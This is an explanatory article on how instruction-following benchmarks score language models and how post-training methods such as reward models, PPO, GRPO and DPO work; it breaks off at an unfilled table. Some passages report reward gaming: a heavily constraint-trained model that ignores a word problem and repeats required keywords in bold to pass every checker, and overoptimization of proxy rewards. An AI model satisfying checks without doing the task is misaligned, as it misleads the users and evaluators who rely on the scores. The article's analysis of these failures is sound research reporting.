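# Instruction-following benchmarks for language models: what they measure and how well gains transfer to other tasks

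## What instruction following means and how models are trained for it

Instruction following is the ability of a language model to do what a prompt asks. An instruction-following benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and a method for scoring the responses. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, alongside its scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Many of the prompts contain explicit requirements, such as a word limit or a keyword that must appear, that a short program can check. Developers also use these checks to train models, which makes the scores harder to interpret because a model may have improved at following instructions in general, or mainly at meeting the kinds of requirements it was trained on.

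Language models learn to follow instructions during post-training, the stages of training that come after pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, and at the end of this stage it tends to continue a prompt instead of replying to it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?", which such a model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy.

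### Two senses of the term

"Instruction following" broadly means doing what the user wants. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) presented InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made by further training GPT-3. They wanted the models to act on a user's intentions, including ones that users seldom write down, such as the wish for a true answer. They mainly measured success by having a team of about 40 contractors compare responses and choose the better one. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

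Only one of the eleven yes-or-no labels in that evaluation recorded whether a response satisfied any explicit constraints in the prompt, such as a two-paragraph limit. InstructGPT satisfied constraints more often than GPT-3, but labelers could still prefer a response that missed one.

In the narrow sense, instruction following is judged only by whether a response meets the stated constraints. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that scores only instructions a program can verify, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a response obeys an instruction like "write with a funny tone". Part of the motive was also practical, since judgements by people or by other language models are expensive and difficult to reproduce, as *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work. *Generalizing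 Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill precise instruction following and defines it as performing a task while adhering to one or more constraints on the output.

Pyatkin and colleagues discuss a prompt that asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word occurs more than once. The recipe is the main task, and the ban on repeated words is the constraint. This constraint is verifiable because a checker (the program that decides whether a response complies) only has to split the text into words and look for duplicates. The checker would accept a string of unrelated words with no repeats, even if it wasn't a recipe. A labeler comparing two responses might well pick a usable recipe even if it repeated words.

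Published scores show that one model can follow instructions better than another in one of the two senses and worse in the other. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Allen Institute for AI on a family of models with fully public training data, lists two benchmarks under instruction following, IFEval and AlpacaEval 2. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model (a language model used to grade or compare responses) prefers a model's answer to a reference answer. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Instruct scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o on IFEval (88.4 to 84.8) but lower on AlpacaEval 2 (38.5 to 65.0).

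### Supervised fine-tuning and preference data

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to reproduce the responses, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining but normally computing the loss only on the response. The InstructGPT training set covered about 13,000 prompts, and labelers wrote many of the examples. Tülu 3 used around a million examples, most of them generated by other models.

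Lambert explains that supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate one given response, token by token. This gives the model no information about which other responses would have been worse, or how whole responses compare. Developers need preference data to provide that information. This data consists of several responses to the same prompt and a record of which one was better.

Ouyang and colleagues asked their labelers to rank four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. This was an efficient way to collect comparisons, because a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so this kind of preference data is noisy even before a model is trained on it.

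A model can make the comparisons instead of people. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Tülu 3 preference set of 270,000 pairs in which GPT-4o chose the better response. A checker can also make the choice. In one experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues paired a response that met every constraint in the prompt with one that missed at least one constraint, and labelled the first as better.

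### The reward model

A reward model is a model trained to score responses. Developers typically build one from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next token with a small component that outputs a single number. Nobody tells the reward model what that number should be, since the data only record which of two responses won. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If responses 1 and 2 to the same prompt have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that a judge chooses response 1 is

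$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Suppose a reward model gives a score of 2.0 to a readable tiramisu recipe that repeats words, and 0.5 to a stilted one that repeats none. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives a predicted probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 82%, that a labeler will choose the readable recipe.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the labeler chose. If the labeler chose the readable recipe, the penalty is about 0.20. If the labeler chose the stilted one because it obeyed the constraint, the penalty is about 1.70, and the update moves the two scores closer together. What a reward model learns about constraints therefore depends on how much weight the people or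 programs that made the choices gave to them.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%. A reward score therefore has no meaning on its own, and this training does not make scores comparable across prompts.

### Reinforcement learning against a reward model

With a reward model, the developer can train on prompts for which nobody has written or ranked responses. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 such prompts. In this process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model being trained, or policy, generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

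They used proximal policy optimization (PPO). A second network, the value function, estimates the reward to expect, because a raw score alone isn't enough to judge whether a response was good for that particular prompt. The reward minus this estimate is the advantage. PPO makes the tokens of a response more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. It also limits the size of each change. If the limit is 20%, for example, PPO stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen from 0.10 to above 0.12 in that round of updates.

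That limit applies to each round separately, and many small steps can still take a policy a long way from where it began. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score for response *y* to prompt *x*, π is the policy, and π_SFT is the model after supervised fine-tuning. If the policy produces a response far more often than the earlier model did, the logarithm is large and the penalty lowers the response's reward. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is used because the reward model's score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality that people want. Past some point, further training can raise the score while real quality levels off or falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

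In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the public announcement of InstructGPT, OpenAI reported that its procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining. It suggested that the training mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had. That description fits training that uses little compute better than it fits current methods, since Lambert reports that reinforcement learning now takes a growing share of the compute used to train leading models.

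### Reinforcement learning against a checker

Developers can train a model on verifiable constraints without a reward model. Lambert and colleagues introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which the model earns a reward only if a program confirms that its response is correct. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer with a known one, and in precise instruction following, it checks whether the response meets the constraint. When a prompt has several constraints, Pyatkin and colleagues add up the rewards for each.

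They trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. GRPO has no value function, which, as *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, is typically a network as large as the policy itself. It draws a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group as its own yardstick. The advantage of response *i* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

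$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at the tiramisu prompt, and the two that repeat no word get a reward of 1 while the other six get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the successful responses more likely and the others less likely. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been larger, about +2.65. If all eight had failed, every reward would have equaled the average and the policy would have learned nothing from the prompt. A policy can therefore learn a constraint this way only if it already satisfies that constraint some of the time.

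The calculation does not depend on whether the recipe works, so two lists of unrelated words would have received the same +1.73. The choice of algorithm is independent of the source of the reward. GRPO works just as well with scores from a reward model, which would at least distinguish a recipe from a word list.

### Direct preference optimization and the order of the stages

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO replaces the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula with the policy's own probabilities, measured relative to those of a fixed reference model. Training then raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, while the reference model limits how far the policy drifts.

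Tülu 3 went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR, and Lambert and colleagues published scores after each stage for their largest model:

| Stage | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4 | 30.4 |
| DPO | 85.0 | 49.8 |
| RLVR | 86.0 | 51.4 |

Training on preferences raised the preference-based score by 19 points and the constraint-based score, IFEval, by less than three. The scales differ, and IFEval had less room to improve, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that broad and narrow instruction following respond to different training.

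Training recipes have since become more elaborate. By late 2026, according to Lambert, several developers were training separate specialist models for different skills, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then using them as teachers for one final model. DeepSeek V4's training used more than ten such specialists. Other developers combine the stages differently, and there is no longer a standard order.

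### Best-of-N sampling, and where benchmarks come in

A reward model can also be used without training the policy further. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Malik and colleagues, who used 16 responses per prompt in their tests, stress that the policy's weights do not change. Each answer takes N times as much computation to generate. The reward model's faults also affect which response the user sees. If it scores readable recipes above compliant ones, best-of-16 will return a recipe full of repeated words even when one of the 16 had none.

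Developers use benchmarks at two points in this process, first to choose a reward model and later to score the finished model with IFEval or a similar test. One item in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, has a prompt asking for the root meaning of "politics" with an emoji at the end of every sentence, and four responses, only one of which complies. A reward model gets the item right if it scores that response highest, and its ranking accuracy is the share of items it gets right. Developers want to use this accuracy to predict which reward model will work best in training, because training a policy against every candidate would take far more compute than running the benchmark.

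## Benchmarks that check responses with a program

IFEval is the most widely used test of precise instruction following, and IFBench, which Pyatkin and colleagues released in 2025, is a harder test of the same kind. Both use short Python programs, rather than people or judge models, to check every response.

### How IFEval works

IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints. Zhou and colleagues drew the constraints from 25 types, which they sorted into nine groups. Several types set a length in words, sentences or paragraphs. Others require or forbid particular keywords, ban commas, specify the language of the response or require all capital letters. Some govern layout, such as an exact number of bullet points or a title in double angle brackets.

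Each type is a template with blanks to fill, so "answer with at least {N} words" becomes a different constraint for each value of N. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an IFEval prompt that asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about how to get a good night's sleep. With the prompt, the benchmark stores a record of the constraint that is never shown to the model. It contains the relation "at least" and the number of words, 400. After the model responds, the word-count checker reads these two values, counts the words in the response and returns "true" if there are 400 or more, regardless of how good the advice is.

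Zhou and colleagues began building the test by attaching random constraints to requests. This method can produce prompts that are impossible to satisfy, such as one that asks for five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, so they used a language model to find the illogical prompts and removed them. The method also gives every constraint of a given type the same wording, and a high score might then mean only that a model knew that wording. They therefore used a language model to rephrase the remaining prompts. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

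### Four scores from the same responses

IFEval reports two kinds of accuracy. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints that a model meets, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which it meets every constraint. Suppose a test has two prompts. The first asks for a blog post with at least 400 words, a title and no commas, and the second asks for a riddle in lowercase letters. If the model uses a comma in the blog post but meets the other three constraints, its instruction-level accuracy is 75%. Its prompt-level accuracy is 50%, because only the riddle meets every constraint in its prompt.

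Prompt-level accuracy falls quickly as prompts include more constraints. If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it meets all the constraints in a three-constraint prompt about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

Real failures are not quite independent. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, placed IFBench constraints in longer conversations and compared 14 models' pass rates with this formula's predictions. Every model beat the prediction, by an average of 3 percentage points with two constraints and 6 with three. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 met 42.3% of the individual constraints in three-constraint tasks. If failures were independent, it would have passed 7.6% of those tasks, but it passed 15.3%. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to failures clustering in tasks that make every constraint hard to meet.

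Each kind of accuracy has a strict and a loose version. Strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it, so a response can fail over something trivial. If a prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks for bold break the match. Loose scoring also checks edited copies of the response, which can have the first line deleted (often something like "Sure, here it is:"), the last line deleted, or the asterisks removed. The possible combinations of these edits give eight versions, including the original, and the response passes if any of them does.

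The edits can also let a response pass when it did not follow the instruction. If the limit is 100 words, a response with a 15-word opening line followed by 95 more words is too long, but it passes under loose scoring because removing the first line brings it under the limit. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose scores as a complement to the strict ones.

The table gives all four scores for two models that Zhou and colleagues tested on IFEval in 2023 and two that Xu and colleagues tested on IFBench in 2026.

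| Model and test | Prompt, strict | Prompt, loose | Instruction, strict | Instruction, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, IFEval | 76.9 | 79.3 | 83.6 | 85.4 |
| PaLM 2 S, IFEval | 43.1 | 47.0 | 55.8 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, IFBench | 44.0 | 44.7 | 45.3 | 46.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B, IFBench | 37.0 | 43.0 | 41.9 | 47.7 |

For PaLM 2 S, the strictest and most lenient scores are 16 points apart. The choice of score can also change which model ranks higher. Qwen3.5 27B leads Gemma 4 12B by seven points on prompt-level strict accuracy but trails it by about one point on instruction-level loose accuracy. Either lead could be due to chance, because a score near 45% on 300 prompts has a 95% confidence interval of about ±5.6 points.

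Developers don't all report the same IFEval score. Dong and colleagues use prompt-level strict accuracy, as do the reports on DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, but the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on a family of Chinese open models, gives the average of all four scores, so IFEval results are hard to compare unless developers state which metric they used.

### How IFBench differs

IFBench keeps IFEval's method but replaces its constraints with 58 new types. Pyatkin and colleagues asked people who use language models which constraints they had tried, added others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying, and kept the ones that a Python function could check. The types fall into seven categories: count, ratio, words, sentence, format, copy and custom. The custom types are complete tasks in themselves, such as counting from 10 to 50 but printing only the multiples of 7.

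Many of the new constraints apply to every sentence or word of a response. One requires each sentence to be a fixed number of words longer than the one before. If that number is two and the first sentence has five words, the next three must have seven, nine and eleven, and the response still has to make sense.

Another requires the last word of each sentence to become the first word of the next, and a response fails if it breaks this rule even once. In Xu and colleagues' test, the checker rejected a poem by Claude Opus 4.6 because one sentence ended with "sea" and the next began with "Sea-light".

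A third constraint sets a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, so a response with six statements needs exactly three questions. The ratio depends on the whole response, and the model can't satisfy it by getting any one sentence right.

The final test has 300 prompts. Except for the custom types, Pyatkin and colleagues attached each constraint to a request from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. They chose requests that are not in the public version of WildChat, so that developers could not have trained on them by accident. Human annotators then checked that each constraint suited its request, since a constraint about code, for instance, makes no sense for a summary. They also looked for prompts where a model could satisfy the request or the constraint but not both. No prompt has more than two constraints, so IFBench's difficulty comes mostly from what each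 constraint requires.

In the single-turn setting, the user gives the request and the constraint together. In the multi-turn setting, the conversation already contains the request and an answer, and the user asks the model to rewrite the answer to meet the constraint. The two settings can give very different scores. A version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that Pyatkin and colleagues had trained on single-turn constraints scored 45.9% in the single-turn setting and 71.7% in the multi-turn one.

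### What programs do well

Checking a response takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer, so nearly all the cost of the test comes from generating the responses, and that cost is also small. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a public leaderboard from an independent testing firm, lists one very small model that completed the test with about 50,000 output tokens.

A program also gives the same verdict every time it checks the same response. Judge models are less consistent. When Xu and colleagues had three of them grade identical responses on another set of tasks, a model's score varied by 5 to 9 points depending on the judge.

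This repeatability holds only while the checking code stays the same, and maintainers do revise it. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model could solve it, and they stored a response that passed. After they updated their checkers to match the latest IFBench code, the stored responses for three of their 1,245 tasks failed. The effect on scores is tiny, but IFBench results from different years may come from slightly different tests.

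### Where programs err

Some of the errors come from the prompts and the stored records. Dong and colleagues reviewed IFEval by hand, also using reports from its users, and listed 49 of its 541 prompts as flawed cases. Most of the flaws are mild. In 29 cases, the prompt asks for all capitals or all lowercase without mentioning English, but the checker also requires the response to be in English. This doesn't affect a model that answers English prompts in English.

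Other flaws make a correct response impossible or get it marked wrong. One prompt requires the letter "o" to appear at least six times, but its stored record specifies fewer than six, so a model that follows the prompt fails. The list has five prompts with such contradictions. Six more combine incompatible constraints, such as repeating a request that contains commas while using no commas. These eleven prompts make up 2% of the test, which is a lot when the best models miss only about 4%. Dong and colleagues also fixed a checker that could count only the letters a to z, although one prompt required the "#" character. They ran their own tests on the corrected version.

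The checkers can also misjudge a response when the prompt and the record are sound. Audits suggest that they mostly err by rejecting responses that a person would accept. For *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, reviewers manually checked 47 rejections and 53 acceptances. They overturned eight of the rejections, or about one in six. In one of these, the response contained enough connecting words, but the program's list of them was incomplete. The reviewers overturned none of the acceptances, although a sample of 53 can't rule out an error rate of up to about 5%. The paper estimates that fixing these errors would raise most models' scores by only one or two points, which seems low when 8% of the sampled verdicts were wrong.

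*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), which tests how well models follow up to 20 instructions at once, describes a similar audit. People labelled 15 to 31 responses for each of 19 checkers without seeing the program's results. The audit found one clear bug, in which the program mistook the opening line of a code block for a short title. After the fix, 18 of the 19 checkers matched the human labels exactly. The other, which checks whether a response names at least two sources, wrongly rejected three of 15 responses.

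That exception is informative because, unlike counting words, recognizing a named source takes some understanding of the text. Several IFBench constraints are hard to check for the same reason. Their checkers have to identify people's names, tell whether a word is French, or count its syllables, and a program can only approximate these tasks with word lists and rules of thumb. The audits above covered other benchmarks, so IFBench's checkers may make errors more often than those audits found.

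Programs that check mathematical answers also tend to reject correct answers more than they accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of the checkers used in RLVR. In one set of results, at least 99% of the mathematical answers that a rule-based program accepted were correct, but it rejected 7% to 14% of the correct answers, often because they were in an unexpected format. Tests used to check code more often make the opposite error and accept wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the errors depends largely on what a checker tests. A checker that looks for an exact form will reject acceptable variants, while one that tests only part of what people want will accept bad work.

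Checkers for instruction following also have the second problem, so a list of unrelated words could pass the tiramisu test. They don't check facts either. One of Zhou and colleagues' examples asks who built the first artificial ice rink and limits the answer to fewer than 487 words. The sample response names John Gamgee, but it would have passed with any other name.

In an extreme example, Pyatkin and colleagues tested a model that they had trained heavily on constraints. The prompt was a word problem about the best price for potted flowers, with four constraints: at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, four required keywords, and the word "interview" at least five times. The model ignored the question and wrote the keywords and "interview" in bold over and over, which can be enough to pass all four checks.

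Adding more constraints of the same sort would not solve this. In a comparison of benchmarks, *LIFT* (2026) classes IFBench as having no content constraints, which are requirements about what a response must cover. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many constraints people use in practice are hard to verify with a program, and that some of those IFBench uses instead can look contrived.

### How the scores have risen

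IFEval was difficult when it appeared in 2023. GPT-4, then among the strongest models, fully satisfied 77% of the prompts. In early 2024, the 7-billion-parameter version of InternLM2 ranked second among models of its size with an average of 48.5% over the four scores. By 2025, according to Pyatkin and colleagues, models with as few as 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80%. Dong and colleagues tested 46 models late that year, and the table compares some of their results with the original ones, all measured by prompt-level strict accuracy.

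| Model | Year of result | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 S | 2023 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2025 | 92.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 95.9 |

The 2025 results use the corrected prompts, which may account for a point or two of the rise. Even so, a 4-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a laptop, now scores higher than GPT-4 did. IFEval also no longer separates good models from one another. The five best open models in Dong and colleagues' tests scored between 90.6% and 92.1%, a difference of about eight prompts.

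Leading models have more room to improve on IFBench than on IFEval. In mid-2025, most of them scored below 50% on IFBench, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, though OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was an exception. The gap between the two tests was even larger for small models. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct satisfied 80.6% of the IFEval prompts but only 22.5% of the IFBench prompts, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct satisfied 71.2% and 26.5%. The IFEval scores are uncertain by several points because Li and colleagues used only 108 prompts, but the gaps are much larger than that, at about 58 and 45 points. Pyatkin and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that models have overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types.

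The best scores have since risen above 80%. On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, xAI's Grok 4.3 leads with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and the Chinese model MiniMax-M3 at 82.9% each, a difference of about one prompt in 300. Pyatkin and colleagues published 29 further constraint types for training alongside the test, so developers have been able to train for this style of constraint from the start, and the rise in scores may partly reflect that training.

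Scores above 80% are also far from typical. Xu and colleagues ran IFBench on seven open models in 2026 with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and prompt-level strict scores ranged from 28.3% for Qwen3.5 4B to 51.0% for Gemma 4 31B. The lack of reasoning probably explains part of the gap between these scores and the top of the leaderboard. On Xu and colleagues' own test, which uses the same constraints in longer conversations, switching reasoning on raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%.

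## Benchmarks that use a language model as judge

Some requirements are easy for a reader to recognize but hard to check with a program. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of several kinds. A content constraint might limit a list of films to Chinese ones released before 1990. A situation constraint is background that should change the answer, as when someone who wants to be more productive at home mentions having a small child. A style constraint sets a manner of writing, such as Shakespeare's with a touch of humor.

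People can judge all of these, but they are slow and expensive. For *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), three experts spent a total of 24 hours grading five models' responses to 50 prompts, for about $1,416. GPT-4 graded the same responses in an hour for $19.40. Most benchmarks with such constraints therefore use a judge model. The judge either compares two whole responses and chooses the better one, or grades a single response against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria for that prompt.

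### Comparing whole responses

Many developers of open models have used AlpacaEval, which compares whole responses. It has 805 instructions typical of what users typed into the demo of Alpaca, an early open model from Stanford University. In the version that Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues describe in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), the tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

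The judge favored long answers. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to give as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%, and when they told it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%. A developer could therefore raise a model's leaderboard rank just by making its answers longer.

To correct for this, they fitted a formula that predicts the judge's choices:

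$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(\theta_m-\theta_b + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta L}{s} + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. θ_m − θ_b is the difference in overall quality between the tested model and the baseline, and γ_x is the difficulty of instruction *x*, which can affect the two models differently. ΔL is the difference in length between their answers, and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the judge, and the tanh function makes each additional stretch of text matter less. Setting ΔL to zero in the fitted formula and recalculating every probability gives an estimate of how the judge would have chosen between answers of equal length.

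Suppose that for one instruction the quality and difficulty terms add up to −0.5, and the tested model's longer answer adds 0.9. The judge then has a 60% probability of preferring that answer. The correction removes the length term, which lowers the probability to 38%.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The ranking of models also moved closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The corrected win rate still depends somewhat on length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one 8-billion-parameter model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% as its length instructions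 changed.

Even with a perfect length correction, an otherwise good answer that misses a constraint could still win. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, the open model WizardLM 13B scored higher than GPT-3.5 on AlpacaEval (89.2% to 86.3%), but GPT-3.5 could handle more constraints. They also had GPT-4 rate the overall quality of responses out of 10 and took any rating above 5 to mean that the response met all its constraints. These verdicts matched those of human experts 67% of the time, compared with 88% when GPT-4 considered each constraint separately.

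### Splitting a prompt into questions

Qin and colleagues split InFoBench's 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary. Its eight questions include whether every review is one sentence long and whether the summary captures the overall sentiment. A model's score is the share of all questions answered "yes", so instructions with more questions count for more.

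The questions also help people agree. Three experts graded the same responses, first with ratings from 1 to 5 and then with the questions, and Qin and colleagues checked how often the experts' grades favored the same response. They used Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.28 for the ratings and 0.53 for the questions. A kappa of 0.53 is only moderate agreement, so the human verdicts used to test judges are also noisy.

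FollowBench measures how performance changes as constraints accumulate. Its 820 instructions come in series that repeat one request and add a constraint at each level, up to five. GPT-4 met every constraint in 84.7% of prompts at level one and 61.9% at level five. Vicuna 7B, a small open model, fell from 60.8% to 23.9%. At level five, GPT-4 met 72.3% of the individual constraints, and the failures clustered in certain prompts, as in Xu and colleagues' test.

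Constraints can also depend on each other. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) introduced ComplexBench, whose 1,150 instructions include conditions and chains of tasks. One prompt asks for a description of a painting, in English if the painting shows an animal and otherwise in Chinese. The *Mona Lisa* shows no animal, so a model that describes it in English has followed the wrong branch and fails every question that depends on that choice. In a chain, a model that fails one task also fails the questions about later tasks.

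GPT-4 scored 0.88 when constraints simply applied together, about 0.77 on chains and on conditions, and 0.68 when a prompt combined the two. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, since one early mistake can make the model fail several questions. But the conditions were also hard in themselves. Wen and colleagues wrote variants of the same prompt with different correct branches, so that a model could not succeed by always choosing the same one. On prompts with nested conditions, GPT-4 got every variant right in only 14.9% of cases.

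For requirements that a program can verify, such as length or keywords, ComplexBench uses GPT-4 only to extract the relevant text and a program to check it. About 17% of the questions in a human-checked sample concerned such requirements. On those questions, this method matched human judgments 95.4% of the time, compared with 82.0% for GPT-4 alone.

### Longer rubrics and stricter scoring

Later benchmarks have more demanding prompts and require a response to satisfy the whole rubric. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, has 1,645 prompts with rubrics written by human experts. In 402 prompts, a single message contains at least six instructions. Another 736 test whether a model still follows instructions from earlier in a conversation, and 507 test whether it follows a system prompt, the standing instructions an app's developer gives it before the user writes anything. The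 experts kept only prompts on which a model had failed, so the test is harder than a random sample of similar requests.

He et al. published one rubric with an expert's verdicts on a response to a request for a revised list of hikes in the Ozarks.

| Question | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Does the response recommend five to eight hikes in the Ozarks? | Yes: eight |
| Is each trail's name in a bold, italic and underlined header? | No: bold only |
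| Do one to three brief paragraphs follow each header? | Yes: two |
| Does the order run from the shortest hike to the longest? | Yes |
| Does each section end with the time the hike takes? | Yes |
| Are the times in hours and minutes, in the requested format? | Yes |
| Have new trails replaced the two that the user rejected? | Yes |

The response satisfies six of the seven criteria. InFoBench would add six out of a possible seven points to the model's total, while AdvancedIF gives the response zero because it fails one criterion. For each type of prompt, He and colleagues calculate the percentage of responses that satisfy every criterion, then average these percentages to get the AdvancedIF score. GPT-5 had the highest average, at 77.9%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 74.7% and Claude 4 Sonnet at 63.8%. GPT-5 scored 86.9% on single messages but about 73% on the other two types.

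The same rule is harder to satisfy when rubrics are longer. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) presents a public test of 75 prompts with 1,559 criteria. Each prompt has 10 to 40 criteria, with a median of 19, and many of the prompts involve work tasks such as scheduling or business writing. In June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the most prompts, 40.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 38.7%. GPT-5.4 passed only 4.9%, and two models passed none.

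Smaller differences in ability can produce gaps this large. If failures were independent, a model that met 95% of criteria would pass about 38% of rubrics with 19 criteria (0.95¹⁹), while one that met 85% would pass about 5%. All-or-nothing scoring would turn this ten-point difference into a gap of more than 30 points. Such scoring suits tasks where one error makes the result unusable, but it is a poor measure of how much of each task a model got right.

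The rubrics also have to capture what the user meant. Mehta and colleagues describe a user who fluently summarizes an economics article in Spanish and asks for help improving their Spanish. A list of beginner's vocabulary might score well under a literal rubric, so the experts write down the user's intent before writing any criteria.

The expert then tests each criterion on the judge by grading a sample response by hand and comparing the two grades. If they differ, the expert checks whether the criterion is ambiguous. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge marked the words "his heart" as a violation, so the expert rewrote the criterion to specify the poetic device. The expert also edits the response so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. This testing matters because developers also use the rubrics as rewards in training.

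### Constraints on parts of a document

The number of criteria in a task doesn't show how closely packed they are. Twenty requirements spread over ten pages may be easier to meet than five in one paragraph. LIFT-Bench, which AI21 Labs released in October 2026, controls this spacing. In each of its 784 tasks, the model writes a document on a topic from a Wikipedia list. Most tasks include an outline, and each constraint applies to one section of it. Density is the number of constraints on a section.

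One task is to write an overview of the Ice Hockey World Championships in three sections. The section on history must describe the origins of the event, explain its significance, use the word "tournament" at least three times, and be in German. Programs check the language and count the uses of "tournament". For the other two constraints, the judge, Google's Gemma 4 31B, receives only the text of that section and one criterion at a time. It rates the section from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as a pass.

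The score for an outlined task is

$$\text{score} = 0.1\,S + 0.9\,C$$

where *S* is the share of structural checks that the response passes, such as having the right headings with text beneath them, and *C* is the share of all other constraints that it meets. A response that follows the outline perfectly and meets nine of 12 other constraints scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.775. A response that gets only the structure right scores 0.1. This differs from IFEval, where a response can get full marks without attempting the main task.

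Two of the benchmark's ten sets of tasks have no outline. Their constraints, at most ten per task, apply to the whole response, and the score is simply the share that the response meets. *LIFT* gives results for 17 models, each of which attempted every task eight times:

| Model | Outlined documents | Whole-response constraints |
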